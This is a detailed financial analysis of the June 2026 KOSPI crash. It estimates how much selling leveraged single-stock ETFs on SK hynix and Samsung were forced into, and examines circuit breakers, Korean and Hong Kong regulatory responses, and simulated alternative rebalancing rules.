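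Micron and SK hynix shares weren't expensive relative to current profits, especially for companies growing so quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Micron's market value at $1.3 trillion after its rise on 25 June. The company had just made a net profit of $28.2 billion in one quarter, so its market value was between 11 and 12 times a year's profit at that rate. At its record value, SK hynix was worth about 14 times its annualized first-quarter operating profit.

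These valuations are modest only if the profits last. Micron earned $1.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and at that rate its market value in June 2026 would have been about 170 times its annual profit. Memory makers' profits have swung this widely before, and shareholders in June were betting on how many years away the next glut was. Micron's long-term contracts make a return to 2025 profits less likely, because even their minimum prices give it a higher margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier boom. But most of its sales were still outside those contracts.

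### Seventeen earlier one-day falls

On the morning after the crash, Tom Lee, head of research at the American firm Fundstrat, advised investors to treat the fall as a chance to buy. Goldstein reports that Lee found 17 earlier days since 2011 on which chip stocks had lost at least 6%. Lee compared them with Tuesday's 7% fall in the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund of American-listed chip stocks.

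| Time after the fall | Median gain | Share of cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12% | 88% |
| Three months | 23% | 88% |
| Six months | 39% | 94% |

These percentages come from very few cases. The 88% figure means that 15 of 17 falls were followed by a gain after one month. Even if the falls were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. They are probably not independent, because large falls tend to cluster, and several falls in one bad month share the same recovery.

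Chip stocks also rose so much between 2011 and 2026 that an investor who bought on almost any day would usually have made money within six months. The VanEck fund was still up 73% for the year after Tuesday's loss. The median gain of 12% is evidence that a crash is a particularly good time to buy only if it is larger than the median gain after an ordinary day.

Tom Lee acknowledged one exception: from 2024 to early 2025, buying after such falls was not profitable. He discounted it because future AI spending was less clear to investors then. But that period was part of the same AI boom, so it may be a better guide to 2026 than falls from the early 2010s, when AI had little effect on memory prices.

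The advice looked excellent for two days, and then the Korean market fell. On 24 July, a month after the crash, the KOSPI closed at about 6,691, 18% below its close on 23 June. By 20 November it was 41% below the June close. The KOSPI is only an indirect test of the advice, since Tom Lee was counting falls in American-listed shares and half of the Korean index has nothing to do with chips. But anyone who applied the rule in Seoul reaches the six-month mark on 23 December, and to break even by then they would need the index to rise 57% from its 4 December level in under three weeks.

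## How much leveraged funds had to sell

Memory makers' sales kept growing after the crash, so a fall of that size may have needed sellers who were not judging demand for chips, such as leveraged ETFs. A fund that promises twice SK hynix's daily return has to sell whenever SK hynix falls, whatever its managers think of AI. The amount depends on the fund's assets, its multiple and the size of the fall, so those three numbers are enough to estimate how much the funds had to sell on 23 June. To have caused the fall, they must also have sold early enough.

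### Keeping the multiple at two

Zhao gives the example of a fund with 100 of investors' money that promises twice a stock's daily return. It borrows another 100 and starts the day with 200 of exposure to the stock. If the stock falls 10%, that exposure shrinks to 180. The fund still owes 100, so its investors have 80 left, a loss of 20%, or twice the stock's fall. The fund's exposure is now 2.25 times its investors' money. To offer twice the return again the next day, it has to sell 20 to bring its exposure down to 160.

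The same steps work for any fund. With assets A, a multiple L and a daily return r, the fund starts with an exposure of LA, and the day's move turns this into LA(1 + r). Its assets become A(1 + Lr), so it now needs an exposure of LA(1 + Lr). The difference is the trade it has to make:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = A(L² − L)r

For a two-times fund, L² − L equals 2, so the fund in the example must sell 20 (100 × 2 × −10% = −20). If the stock does not move, the fund has nothing to trade, so rebalancing can make a fall larger but cannot start one.

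Inverse funds gain when the stock falls, but they also have to sell, which adds to the other funds' sales. An inverse fund with 100 of assets and a target of minus two times the stock's return has a short position of 200, meaning it has sold 200 of the stock without owning it. After a 10% fall, its assets have grown to 120, so it needs a short position of 240. Its existing position is now worth only 180, so it must sell another 60. That is three times as much as an ordinary two-times fund of the same size would sell, because L² − L equals 6 when L is −2 and 2 when L is 2.

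Korea's two inverse funds were too small to matter much. Individuals bought a net 0.3 trillion won of them between their launch on 27 May and 19 June, compared with 8.2 trillion won of the leveraged funds (Park 2026, *Retail Investors Pour 8 Trillion Won into Semiconductor 2x ETFs*).

Those figures come from Jang Geun-hyuk, a researcher at the Korea Capital Market Institute, who also estimated the funds' trades on 19 June. SK hynix rose 2.9% that day, and the Korean leveraged funds tied to it started the day with 8.7 trillion won. By the formula, they had to buy about 505 billion won of exposure. Jang estimated that they bought 530 billion won, with 260 billion in shares and 270 billion in futures.

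### An estimate for 23 June

On 19 June, the last trading day before the KOSPI's record, the Korean funds held 9.15 trillion won on SK hynix and 5.22 trillion on Samsung Electronics. After SK hynix fell 12.47% and Samsung fell 12.31%, the funds would have had to sell about 2.3 trillion won of exposure to SK hynix and 1.3 trillion to Samsung.

The funds in Hong Kong were larger. At the close on 22 June, the two-times SK hynix fund run by CSOP, a Hong Kong asset manager, had assets of HK$132.1 billion, and its Samsung fund had HK$32.9 billion, according to 李 (2026) in *韩国综指大跌9.99%，全球做多三星、海力士杠杆基金跌幅超20%！韩国监管直指产品多重风险*. The SK hynix fund had opened only in October 2025, passed HK$100 billion on 17 June, and by 22 June was the largest exchange-traded product in Hong Kong. These funds hold swaps with banks rather than shares, but a bank that hedges such a swap has to make the same trade the fund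 would make if it held the shares.

The table converts Hong Kong dollars at about 197 won each.

| Funds | Assets, trillion won | Fall in the stock | Required sales, trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, SK hynix | 9.15 (19 June) | 12.47% | 2.3 |
| Korea, Samsung Electronics | 5.22 (19 June) | 12.31% | 1.3 |
| Hong Kong, SK hynix | 26.0 (22 June) | 12.47% | 6.5 |
| Hong Kong, Samsung Electronics | 6.5 (22 June) | 12.31% | 1.6 |
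| Total | 46.9 | | 11.7 |

The total is about $7.6 billion, or a fifth of the 59.9 trillion won that changed hands on the whole KOSPI that day. The next day, 金融界's *分析师：杠杆ETF周二抛售60亿美元韩国芯片股 放大了股票跌幅* (2026) cited analysts who estimated $6 billion (9.2 trillion won), or about 14% of the day's trading in the two stocks. That percentage looks too low, because it implies that the two stocks traded about 66 trillion won, more than the entire KOSPI. The analysts may have counted trades that the KOSPI total leaves out, such as those on Nextrade.

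Goldman Sachs' figures give a similar amount. According to XTB's *Korean stocks retreat pressuring global sentiments*, the bank estimated that a 5% move would require trades of about $2.0 billion in SK hynix and $1.45 billion in Samsung. Required trades grow in proportion to the move, so the falls on 23 June would have required about $8.6 billion in sales if the funds were about as large as when Goldman made its estimate. Goldman's scaled-up Samsung figure is almost twice the one in the table, perhaps because it includes leveraged index funds, which also own Samsung.

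The table leaves out the effect of SK hynix's rise on Monday 22 June, which would have lifted the Korean funds tied to the stock to about 10.2 trillion won and added about 0.26 trillion won to Tuesday's sales. It also omits the inverse funds and the three-times funds that Leverage Shares had listed in London on 12 June.

Other corrections reduce the total. Zhao puts the peak assets of all leveraged funds on Samsung at 6.6 trillion won, almost entirely in Korea, which conflicts with 李's figure for Hong Kong. Without the Hong Kong Samsung fund, required sales come to about 10.1 trillion won. Brokerages that make a market in the Korean funds hold some of the units and usually hedge them with short positions. As prices fall, they have to reduce those positions by buying back shares, which cancels out the funds' sales on those units. Jang estimated that individuals held 6.6 trillion won of the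 SK hynix funds and 4 trillion of the Samsung funds. If only those holdings count, the Korean funds' sales fall from 3.6 trillion won to 2.6 trillion.

New money going into the funds was a larger offset. A two-times fund needs two won of exposure for every won invested. Individuals put 1.14 trillion won into three of the Korean funds on 23 June, which could have led funds and brokerages to buy up to 2.3 trillion won of exposure, nearly two-thirds of what the Korean funds had to sell. The offset would have been smaller if individuals bought their units from ordinary investors rather than brokerages. No comparable figures exist for investors in the Hong Kong funds, which had to sell more than twice as much.

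Even after these corrections, the required sales were large compared with the 8.6 trillion won in net sales by foreigners and institutions on the Korea Exchange. They cannot all be counted as part of that figure, because funds and banks trade partly in futures and partly after hours. Selling futures still puts downward pressure on share prices through arbitrage.

### Two per cent or twenty-two

In Jang's study, the Korean funds' rebalancing in shares averaged 1.6% of daily trading in Samsung and 2.1% in SK hynix. Zhao's average for SK hynix is about ten times as high, at 22.4%, with a peak of 50.4%. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two studies count.

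Jang's percentages leave out futures, which made up about half of the funds' trading in the 19 June example. Including them would raise the SK hynix average from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Jang also counted only funds listed in Korea, while Zhao counted funds worldwide. In the days before the crash, the Korean funds held about a quarter of the combined Korean and Hong Kong assets tied to SK hynix, so adding the Hong Kong funds would raise the average to about 16%.

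The different dates probably explain most of the remaining gap. Jang's study ends on 19 June, while Zhao's data run well into the summer, when prices swung more and the funds had to trade more. Zhao also compares all rebalancing, including the part done in futures, with trading in shares alone. The 22.4% therefore measures pressure on the stock, and the funds' own trades made up a smaller percentage of trading in the shares.

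Zhao's count is more useful for explaining a fall in Seoul, because a bank that hedges a Hong Kong fund sells the same shares as a Korean fund does. Zhao works through the figures for 5 June, when SK hynix closed 9.9% lower and leveraged products tied to the company held 21.5 trillion won worldwide. Multiplying each fund's assets by its L² − L and adding the results gives 43.3 trillion won. The required sale was 9.9% of that, or 4.3 trillion won.

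This was only 0.3% of SK hynix's market value, but it was 36% of a normal day's trading, because investors traded just 0.8% of the company on an average day. The funds had to sell near the close, a period that normally handled about a tenth of the day's trading, so their order was more than three times the usual volume for that period.

By 23 June, the same percentage fall required leveraged funds to sell far more, because the rally had made them larger. The Korean SK hynix funds alone had grown from 4.84 trillion won on 10 June to 9.15 trillion on 19 June, and about 3.6 trillion of that growth came from the rising share price rather than new money.

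Some people in the industry gave figures well outside this range. *SK Hynix ETF Boom Is Becoming a Force in the Stock's Trading* (Yang and Vishnoi, 2026) quotes Sandeep Rao, an analyst at Leverage Shares, who estimated that leveraged products and the related hedging made up 60 to 70% of trading in SK hynix. This measure is much broader than rebalancing, because investors traded the funds' units all day and every large purchase or sale could lead a brokerage to hedge in the shares. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, found that trading in the Korean funds reached around 40% of KOSPI turnover on peak days.

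CSOP's chief investment officer, by contrast, said that the daily rebalancing of its SK hynix fund had a limited effect on the market. The fund was then worth roughly $10 billion. By 22 June it had grown to about $17 billion, and Tuesday's fall required it to sell some 6.5 trillion won of exposure. A sale of that size, almost 40% of an average day's trading in SK hynix, is hard to describe as limited.

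But a large required trade does not necessarily have a large effect on prices. Jang found that SK hynix's volatility, a measure of how widely its price swings, rose from 90% before the funds' launch to 101% afterwards.

| | Volatility before 27 May | 27 May to 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 90% | 101% |
| Micron | 85% | 126% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 46% | 75% |
| S&P 500 | 14% | 17% |

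The Korean funds did not trade Micron, yet its volatility rose by 41 percentage points, nearly four times as much as SK hynix's. Jang concluded that the funds might have added to the swings but that chip stocks had become more volatile everywhere. The comparison is good evidence that the funds did not cause all of the turbulence in early June. However, it does not fully isolate their effect, because Micron's price also reacts to Korean prices. It also ends two trading days before the crash, when the funds were close to their largest.

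### Too late for the first eight per cent

When the circuit breaker stopped trading on 23 June, the KOSPI was already down about 8.1%, and the closing auction was more than 45 minutes away. Zhao writes that managers normally rebalance during that auction or immediately after it, because its price determines how much they must trade. The Hong Kong funds' prospectuses also require rebalancing at or around the Seoul close. Most of the funds' own orders therefore came after four-fifths of the day's fall had occurred.

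Rebecca Sin, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, blamed Tuesday's selling pressure on the funds' mechanical rebalancing, which she said amplified the fall. Her claim is plausible for the end of the day, but it doesn't explain the circuit breaker unless the funds did much of their selling well before the close.

The closing auction was too small to absorb everything the leveraged funds had to sell on 23 June. Financial News (2026) reported in July that on days when the stocks moved more than 10%, the auction's share of trading had risen from 6.6% before the funds' launch to 9.1% for SK hynix, and from 5.3% to 8.9% for Samsung. The increase suggests that the funds were trading in the auction. But if investors traded twice as much SK hynix as usual on 23 June, 9.1% of that trading would be about 3 trillion won, and the Korean and Hong Kong funds had to sell nearly 9 trillion won. They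 must have traded the rest in futures, after hours, directly with other institutions or earlier in the day.

The price moves late in the day also don't match the funds' selling very well. The funds had to sell about three times as much SK hynix as Samsung, and an analyst told Financial News that SK hynix had fewer waiting orders to absorb such sales. If the funds' orders had driven the late fall, SK hynix should have fallen more than Samsung. But from about 14:20 to the close, SK hynix lost another 1.9 percentage points and Samsung lost another 4.3.

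Selling in anticipation fits both observations better. The rebalancing formula and the funds' assets are public. At 14:20, with SK hynix down 10.59% and Samsung down 8.06%, any trader could have calculated that the Korean and Hong Kong funds would have to sell about 9.3 trillion won by the end of the day if prices didn't change. A trader who expected this to push prices down could sell first and buy back from the funds in the closing auction. The early sales would deepen the fall before the halt, and the later purchases would support SK hynix's price at the close.

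AMRO also warns that fast automated traders, including foreign firms, can trade ahead of the funds. *미국도 있는데 왜 한국만 시끄럽나"...'삼전닉스' 쏠림에 K-레버리지 몸살* (최, 2026) links the growth of leveraged funds listed overseas to more momentum trading by foreigners, who sell what is falling and buy what is rising, and to larger swings near the Seoul close. Foreigners were heavy net sellers on 23 June, but nobody has published a record of who sold early that day to buy back from the funds.

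Anticipation cannot explain how the fall began, either. Just after the opening on Tuesday, the KOSPI was only slightly below Monday's close, so traders had little selling by the funds to anticipate. Something else must have pushed prices down first, possibly a bad report about SK hynix or profit-taking by foreign investors. The expected selling by the funds would then have grown with every further percentage point of decline.

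### American funds and the fall in New York

American leveraged funds were much larger than the Korean ones. They held more than $220 billion of the over $290 billion in leveraged funds worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *Warning Lights Flash for Leveraged ETFs as Korean AI Stocks Plunge*. Barclays equity strategist Alexander Altmann estimated that they had traded an average of $20 billion a day to rebalance over the previous ten trading days, about four times the average for the year. Strategists at the Japanese bank Nomura estimated that leveraged funds had to trade about $9 billion for every 1% move in the market.

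By Nomura's estimate, leveraged funds would have had to sell about $13 billion on 23 June based on the S&P 500's fall of 1.44%, or about $30 billion based on the Nasdaq-100's fall of 3.29%. The second figure may be more accurate because many of the largest leveraged funds track technology shares. Both figures are larger than the estimate for the Korean stocks, but the American market could absorb far more selling. AMRO later estimated American rebalancing at about $50 billion a day, equal to only 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures.

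*Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix plunge rattles global markets* (Kim, 2026) reports that Charlie McElligott, a strategist at Nomura, thought the sell-off had spread from Seoul to New York. He called Korea "ground zero" for investment in the scarce parts that AI depends on, and argued that leveraged funds had turned a small shock into a global sell-off.

The order of events supports part of this claim. Memory stocks fell in Seoul first, and Micron fell by a similar amount when New York opened. But the Korean and Hong Kong funds were tied to other companies, so they had no reason to sell Micron. For the fall to spread to New York, investors had to see Korean prices and decide to sell American shares. American leveraged funds would have had to sell only after that. "Hurricane" is also an exaggeration outside chip stocks, since European markets lost little and six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors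 rose.

Rocky Fishman of Asym Research accepted that leveraged funds can make a volatile stock such as SK hynix move faster, but thought the underlying cause was individual investors' eagerness to share in the exceptional returns on AI.

Jang's figures on what individuals bought partly support Fishman. Individuals were already enthusiastic about chips before the single-stock funds launched. In the 20 trading days before the launch, they put a net 3.4 trillion won into other Korean chip ETFs, almost a third of all their ETF purchases. In the first week after it, they switched to selling those older ETFs, at an average of 287 billion won a day, while pouring money into the new funds.

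Investors who made that switch were still betting on chips, but through a two-times fund. Such a fund has to cut its exposure on the day prices fall, even if every one of its investors wants to hold on. An ordinary chip ETF does not have to sell its shares just because their price has fallen, and a brokerage gives a borrower time to add collateral before it sells.

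## Whether the halt and the later fund rules steadied the market

On 23 June the circuit breaker stopped continuous trading in Seoul for half an hour, which delayed the leveraged funds and any traders trying to sell ahead of them. The KOSPI was down 8.07% when trading stopped and 9.99% at the close. The halt did not end the fall, though it may have made it smaller or larger. Korea's authorities announced new rules for the funds on 16 July, too late to affect the crash, but the market's behaviour afterwards is a rough test of how much the funds had contributed to its swings.

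### The case for a halt

American exchanges and their regulator agreed on circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual argument for them, which is that a halt lets brokers contact their clients, take new instructions and ask for more collateral. Potential buyers need time too, because a pension fund cannot decide in a few seconds whether a company that has just lost a tenth of its value is cheap. Until it decides, prices can fall well below what it would be willing to pay.

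These benefits were probably small on 23 June. Korean brokerages do not make forced sales on the day of a fall, so 20 extra minutes made little difference to most people with margin loans. Individuals also had plenty of cash and bought a record amount that day, though the daily totals do not separate purchases before the halt from those after it.

The halt could not reduce the leveraged funds' sales, which depended on the size of the day's fall. It only shortened the time for those sales, because continuous trading resumed about 16 minutes before the closing auction.

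### The magnet effect

Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares can't sell during a halt, even if more bad news arrives, and so may sell early to be safe. Others who foresee those sales may sell even earlier, and the index can then reach the halt threshold on a day when it otherwise wouldn't have. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market whose investors know the halt rule. As the index approaches the threshold, prices swing much more, trading jumps, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers ran the model with and without a circuit breaker to isolate its effect. Share prices were generally lower with the circuit breaker. The researchers' analysis of real market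 data supported the model's predictions.

According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker's effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. A halt hurts people who need to pass on a risk they can no longer carry, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. Seoul had both kinds of trading in June. Foreign investors were cutting holdings that had become too large, while units of the new leveraged funds changed hands more than once a day on average.

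China's experience is the best-known warning that trading halts can fail to steady a market. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended trading for the day if the fall reached 7%. The rule closed the market early on 4 and 7 January, and regulators then suspended it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to news and contributed to volatility and speculation.

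Korea's rule is much less likely to cause that kind of rush. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, the index had only two more percentage points to fall before investors were locked in for the day. In Korea the next threshold after 8% is 15%, and the market closes for the day only at 20%.

There is also more direct evidence that investors hurry to trade when a halt approaches. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings while the rest of the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit-breaker threshold. An approaching halt can explain this rush to buy, which panic selling cannot. However, the small number of shares weakens the evidence.

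*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that price limits on individual shares had a cooling-off effect, the opposite of a magnet effect. This finding and that of a magnet effect for trading halts may both be right, because investors can still trade at a limit price but not during a halt.

On 23 June the KOSPI fell faster as it approached the threshold. Between 14:20 and the halt it lost about 4.2 points a minute, twice its average pace since the opening. That fits the magnet effect, a rush to sell before trading stops, but it also fits ordinary fear or selling ahead of the leveraged funds. The magnet effect cannot explain the further fall after the halt, because trading resumed after 14:50, when no first- or second-stage halt could start.

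*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on how violently prices are moving rather than on how far they have fallen. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Such a rule might not have triggered a halt on 23 June, because the decline was slow, with the index taking more than five hours to fall 8%.

### Eleven halts in one year

The KOSPI had six circuit-breaker halts before 2026, according to the totals in *Kospi triggers circuit breaker for 5th time this year* (Kim, 2026). It had eleven more between March and early November.

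| Date | Halt began | KOSPI at or just after the halt | Close | Reason reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | | | −12.1% | War between the US and Iran |
| 9 March | | | | Rising oil prices |
| 8 June | about 9:03 | about 7,452 (−8.7%) | 7,484.41 (−8.3%) | US chip sell-off, interest rates |
| 23 June | 14:33 | about 8,379 (−8.1%) | 8,203.84 (−10.0%) | SK hynix report, US technology losses |
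| 26 June | 12:10 | 8,198.33 (−8.2%) | 8,411.21 (−5.8%) | Dear memory reducing demand, profit-taking |
| 7 July | 13:51 | 7,404.48 (−8.0%) | | Doubts that record AI earnings would last |
| 13 July | 13:28 | 6,871.20 (−8.1%) | | Profit-taking after SK hynix's US listing |
| 28 July | | | about 6,026 (−10.8%) | |
| 29 July | 12:31 | | | Doubts about AI spending |
| 15 October | | | | |
| 6 November | 9:03 | 4,923.47 (−8.6%) | 5,059.69 (−6.0%) | Fear of tighter US regulation of AI |

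The July figures come from CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026), Financial News' *KOSPI triggers circuit breaker after sharp sell-off in electronics and chip stocks* (2026), The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and Zhao. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi nosedives over 8% within minutes of opening, circuit breaker triggered* (2026) gives the 8 June level as 7,551.89, but its reported 8.68% loss implies about 7,452.

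Accounts also disagree on the number of halts. 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, counts the 6 November halt as the eleventh of the year, which matches the list above, but The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls it the tenth. The Korea Times' count had been one too low since July, when it called the halt on the 29th the eighth. That halt was the ninth, since Financial News had counted the seventh on 13 July and there was another on the 28th.

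In the six cases with a closing figure, the KOSPI closed below the level of the halt three times (4 March, 23 June and 28 July) and above it three times (8 June, 26 June and 6 November).

The contrast between 23 and 26 June suggests that a halt may work if it comes early enough, but the events of 6 November weaken that inference. Investors had more than two and a half hours of continuous trading after the halt on 26 June, compared with 16 minutes on the 23rd. The index fell as low as 8,126.84 on the 26th, but it recovered to 8,278.21 by 13:14 and closed higher still. On 6 November the halt came three minutes after the opening, yet Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange had to impose a sidecar at 9:34, almost as soon as trading resumed. The KOSPI still recovered part of its loss by the close, according to Park's *Black Friday* (2026).

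Nobody can tell from these days what a halt caused, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without it. Chen and colleagues could run their model again without the circuit breaker, but that comparison is impossible for the real market on 23 June. The halts are also hard to compare with each other because they came at different times of day and after different news. Some recoveries would have happened anyway, since investors often buy after an 8% fall.

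It would be fairer to compare the halt days with days when the index fell almost 8%. Even that would miss part of the magnet effect, because investors on those days also knew that a halt was close. The KOSDAQ lost 7.94% on 23 June and narrowly avoided a halt, but it has different companies and investors.

A circuit breaker also does nothing to limit sudden rises. According to Zhao, the milder sidecar rule interrupted program trading 31 times between 27 May and 24 August, 15 of them after prices jumped. Leveraged funds could have contributed to moves in both directions.

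### Why Korea allowed the funds and then restricted them

Korea had approved the single-stock funds partly to keep money at home, because its investors could already buy similar ones in Hong Kong. *Korea’s leveraged ETF expansion aims to stem overseas outflows* adds that money leaving for funds in Hong Kong and the United States may have weakened the won.

Lee Chan-jin, the Financial Supervisory Service head who regretted not blocking the funds, said on 22 June that the plan to bring money back had not worked very well and that the side effects had become "too severe" (Kwon 2026, *Lee Chan-jin*). He also complained that only asset managers and brokerages were profiting, and compared them to the person who takes a cut at a gambling table.

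Officials took more than three weeks to act on that regret with new rules. The Financial Services Commission published the main measures on 16 July in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). With immediate effect, it suspended new listings and banned firms from advertising the existing funds. It also raised the minimum deposit for individuals from 10 million won to 30 million (about $20,000) and required them to hold it entirely in cash. Until then, investors could count 70% of the value of their shares and bonds towards the deposit.

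The deposit rule covered existing investors who wanted to buy more, and it applied to single-stock leveraged funds listed in Korea and abroad. The Financial Services Commission had planned to introduce the higher amount around 5 August and the cash requirement around 19 August, but it moved both to 31 July in *FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). It also closed a loophole by counting money from a share sale only once it had arrived, two trading days after the sale.

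These rules limited who could buy the funds, and the authorities did not address how the funds traded until the end of July. On 28 July the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, asked managers to rebalance earlier and spread out their trades instead of concentrating them just before the close. The KOSPI fell 10.8% that day. On 29 July, as the index fell far enough to trigger another halt, Lee and the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, separately apologised for the funds. Koo told the National Assembly that officials had "failed to thoroughly anticipate the future repercussions", according to Zhao.

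The industry responded on 30 July. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage* reports that firms would spread rebalancing through the trading day and after the close, and that the brokerages making a market in the funds would trade less.

Many investors thought the government had acted too late. They had put about 78 trillion won into KOSPI shares in May and June (Lee and Cha, 2026, *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*), and the index then lost 22% in July. Critics in Financial News' *If Only Retail Investors Are Targeted, Is a Leveraged ETF Really Fair?* (2026) also objected that the July measures put pressure only on individuals. The objection was reasonable, because the deposit rule did not restrict professional traders who sold ahead of the funds.

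*KOSPI ETF Turmoil Catches Wall Street's Attention* (Seong, 2026) contrasts Korea's late response with the approach in the United States, which in effect limits new leveraged funds to twice the daily return. But the Korean funds also aimed for twice the daily return, so the American limit would not have prevented them. They were dangerous because they were large compared with normal trading in two companies' shares.

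### Less trading in the funds, but not much less rebalancing

Trading in the funds fell 94% once the deposit rule took effect, from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). From 19 August, new investors also had to complete three hours of lessons and practise on a trading simulator for at least an hour a day on five trading days. By the end of August, trading was about one-nineteenth of its level before the rules, according to Financial News' *Targeting 'Samsung Electronics', Leverage Frenzy Crashes Over 30 Million Won Barrier* (2026).

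Investors took out much less money than that drop suggests. They withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August, and individuals sold a net 1.8 trillion won of the funds in the month after the rule began. The funds had been worth 11.09 trillion won on 15 July, according to Financial News' *Single-Stock Leverage Rules to Be Brought Forward* (2026). Most of the money therefore seems to have stayed in the funds, although steep price falls in late July made the withdrawals a larger share of what remained.

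The amount a fund has to rebalance depends on its assets, not on how often investors trade its units. Less trading in the units reduces the hedging that brokerages do during the day, but the closing order stays almost as large unless investors withdraw their money or prices fall. AMRO similarly criticises Korea's measures for mainly cooling demand for the funds, and says the rebalancing also needs attention.

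The deposit rule could make a crash worse on the day. Individuals' purchases of the funds on 23 June probably offset some of the funds' selling, and a rule that keeps such buyers out removes that support. The rule helps only if it has kept the funds smaller before the crash.

After seven halts in just over seven weeks, the KOSPI had none between 29 July and 15 October. This is the best evidence in favour of the rules, but several other things had also changed by early August. Individuals had repaid much of their borrowing, and overseas hedge funds had closed large positions. Share prices were lower, which made the leveraged funds smaller even without withdrawals.

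Large swings returned in the autumn. On 5 November the KOSPI was down 5.6% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026), and the year's eleventh halt came the next day. On 23 November the exchange imposed a sidecar for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

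The fall on 6 November had a much clearer foreign cause than the one on 23 June. The Nasdaq Composite had lost 5.52% overnight and Nvidia 9.3%, according to 윤, and the KOSPI closed 6% lower. In June the KOSPI lost 10% a few hours after American chip stocks had closed at a record. A smaller fall after worse foreign news is what one would expect if the leveraged funds were magnifying falls less by November, but two days are far too few to establish that.

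### Hong Kong's flexible multiple

Hong Kong's regulator did more than Korea's to change the size of the funds' trades. On 24 July the Securities and Futures Commission told providers of funds whose capacity depends heavily on market conditions to use a leverage multiple that can change daily. According to Conventus Law, the maximum is still two, and managers must publish the next day's target multiple after each close. CSOP, whose SK hynix fund was by far the largest, chose a range of 1.1 to 2 from 3 August.

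A small cut in the leverage multiple makes the required rebalancing trade much smaller. Lowering the multiple from 2 to 1.8 reduces L² − L in the rebalancing formula from 2 to 1.44, which makes the trade 28% smaller. At a multiple of 1.1, the trade is almost 95% smaller than at 2.

However, the manager has to cut the fund's multiple before a crash, because cutting it during one means selling much more. CSOP's SK hynix fund started 23 June with assets of about 26 trillion won and had to sell about 6.5 trillion won of exposure to keep its multiple at two. Ending the day at a multiple of 1.1 would have required selling about 24 trillion won.

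If the fund had started with exposure of 1.8 times its assets, it could have sold far less. After SK hynix fell 12.47%, its exposure would have been about 41 trillion won and its assets 20.2 trillion, a multiple of 2.03. It could have sold only about 0.6 trillion won to get back under the limit of two, then waited for a calmer day to return to 1.8. A flexible multiple therefore helps most when managers use it to leave room for a fall, though investors then gain less when the stock rises.

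### Simulations of other rules

Zhao tested several alternative rules in a model of the Korean market, replaying the shocks from 27 May to 31 July under each one. Traders in the model can foresee the funds' orders and trade ahead of them, and the funds then react to the prices those traders have moved. The strength of this feedback, called the loop gain, is the share of a closing-price move that comes from the funds reacting to that same move.

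SK hynix's annualised volatility over the period was 136.7%, and in the model it would have been 100% if the funds had been too small to affect the price.

| Rule for the funds | Simulated volatility of SK hynix |
|---|---|
| Rebalance at the close (the existing practice) | 136.7% |
| Funds rebalance at two different times of day | 146.9% |
| Funds rebalance at five different times of day | at least 155.7% |
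| Rebalance every second day | 143.2% |
| Rebalance at both the opening and the close | 120.5% |
| Fixed multiple of 1.8 | 132.4% |
| Limit orders to what the closing auction can absorb | 122.3% |
| Use a three-day average price | about 116% |
| Use a five-day average price | 110.7% |

Spreading the trades increases volatility in the model. News that arrives overnight accounts for about half of the information in a day's price, and the funds will have to respond to it no matter when they trade. Traders who know this can act at the opening, hours before the funds do. In Zhao's estimates, splitting an order in two also moves the price about 20% more in total, because each half moves it about 60% as much as the full order would.

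That result may not apply to what Korean managers did. In the harmful version, each fund sizes its trade by the price when it rebalances. The industry's guidance describes spreading the trades but still sizing them by the closing price, and Zhao found that trading partly outside the auction on those terms made little difference to investors' losses. It is not clear which version managers adopted.

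Rebalancing at the opening and again at the close works better because the first trade adjusts for the overnight news before others can trade ahead of the funds during the day. With both trades, the funds' investors would have lost 592 billion won to other traders on the SK hynix products, instead of 1.38 trillion. The size of the benefit depends on how many other investors take part in the opening auction, which normally handles about a third as much trading as the closing one.

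This rule would have done little on 23 June, though. The KOSPI opened only 0.34% lower, and nearly all of its fall came during the session. If the two chipmakers' shares also opened only slightly lower, the funds would still have had to make almost their entire trade at the close.

Having the funds follow an average price would have helped more that day. With a three-day average, Tuesday's fall would have moved that price by only about a third as much, and the rest of the adjustment would have come on later days. But the funds would no longer deliver twice the stock's return each day, which is what investors bought them for. Zhao estimates that daily returns would typically deviate from that target by about 8.5%, though the deviations largely cancel out over longer periods.

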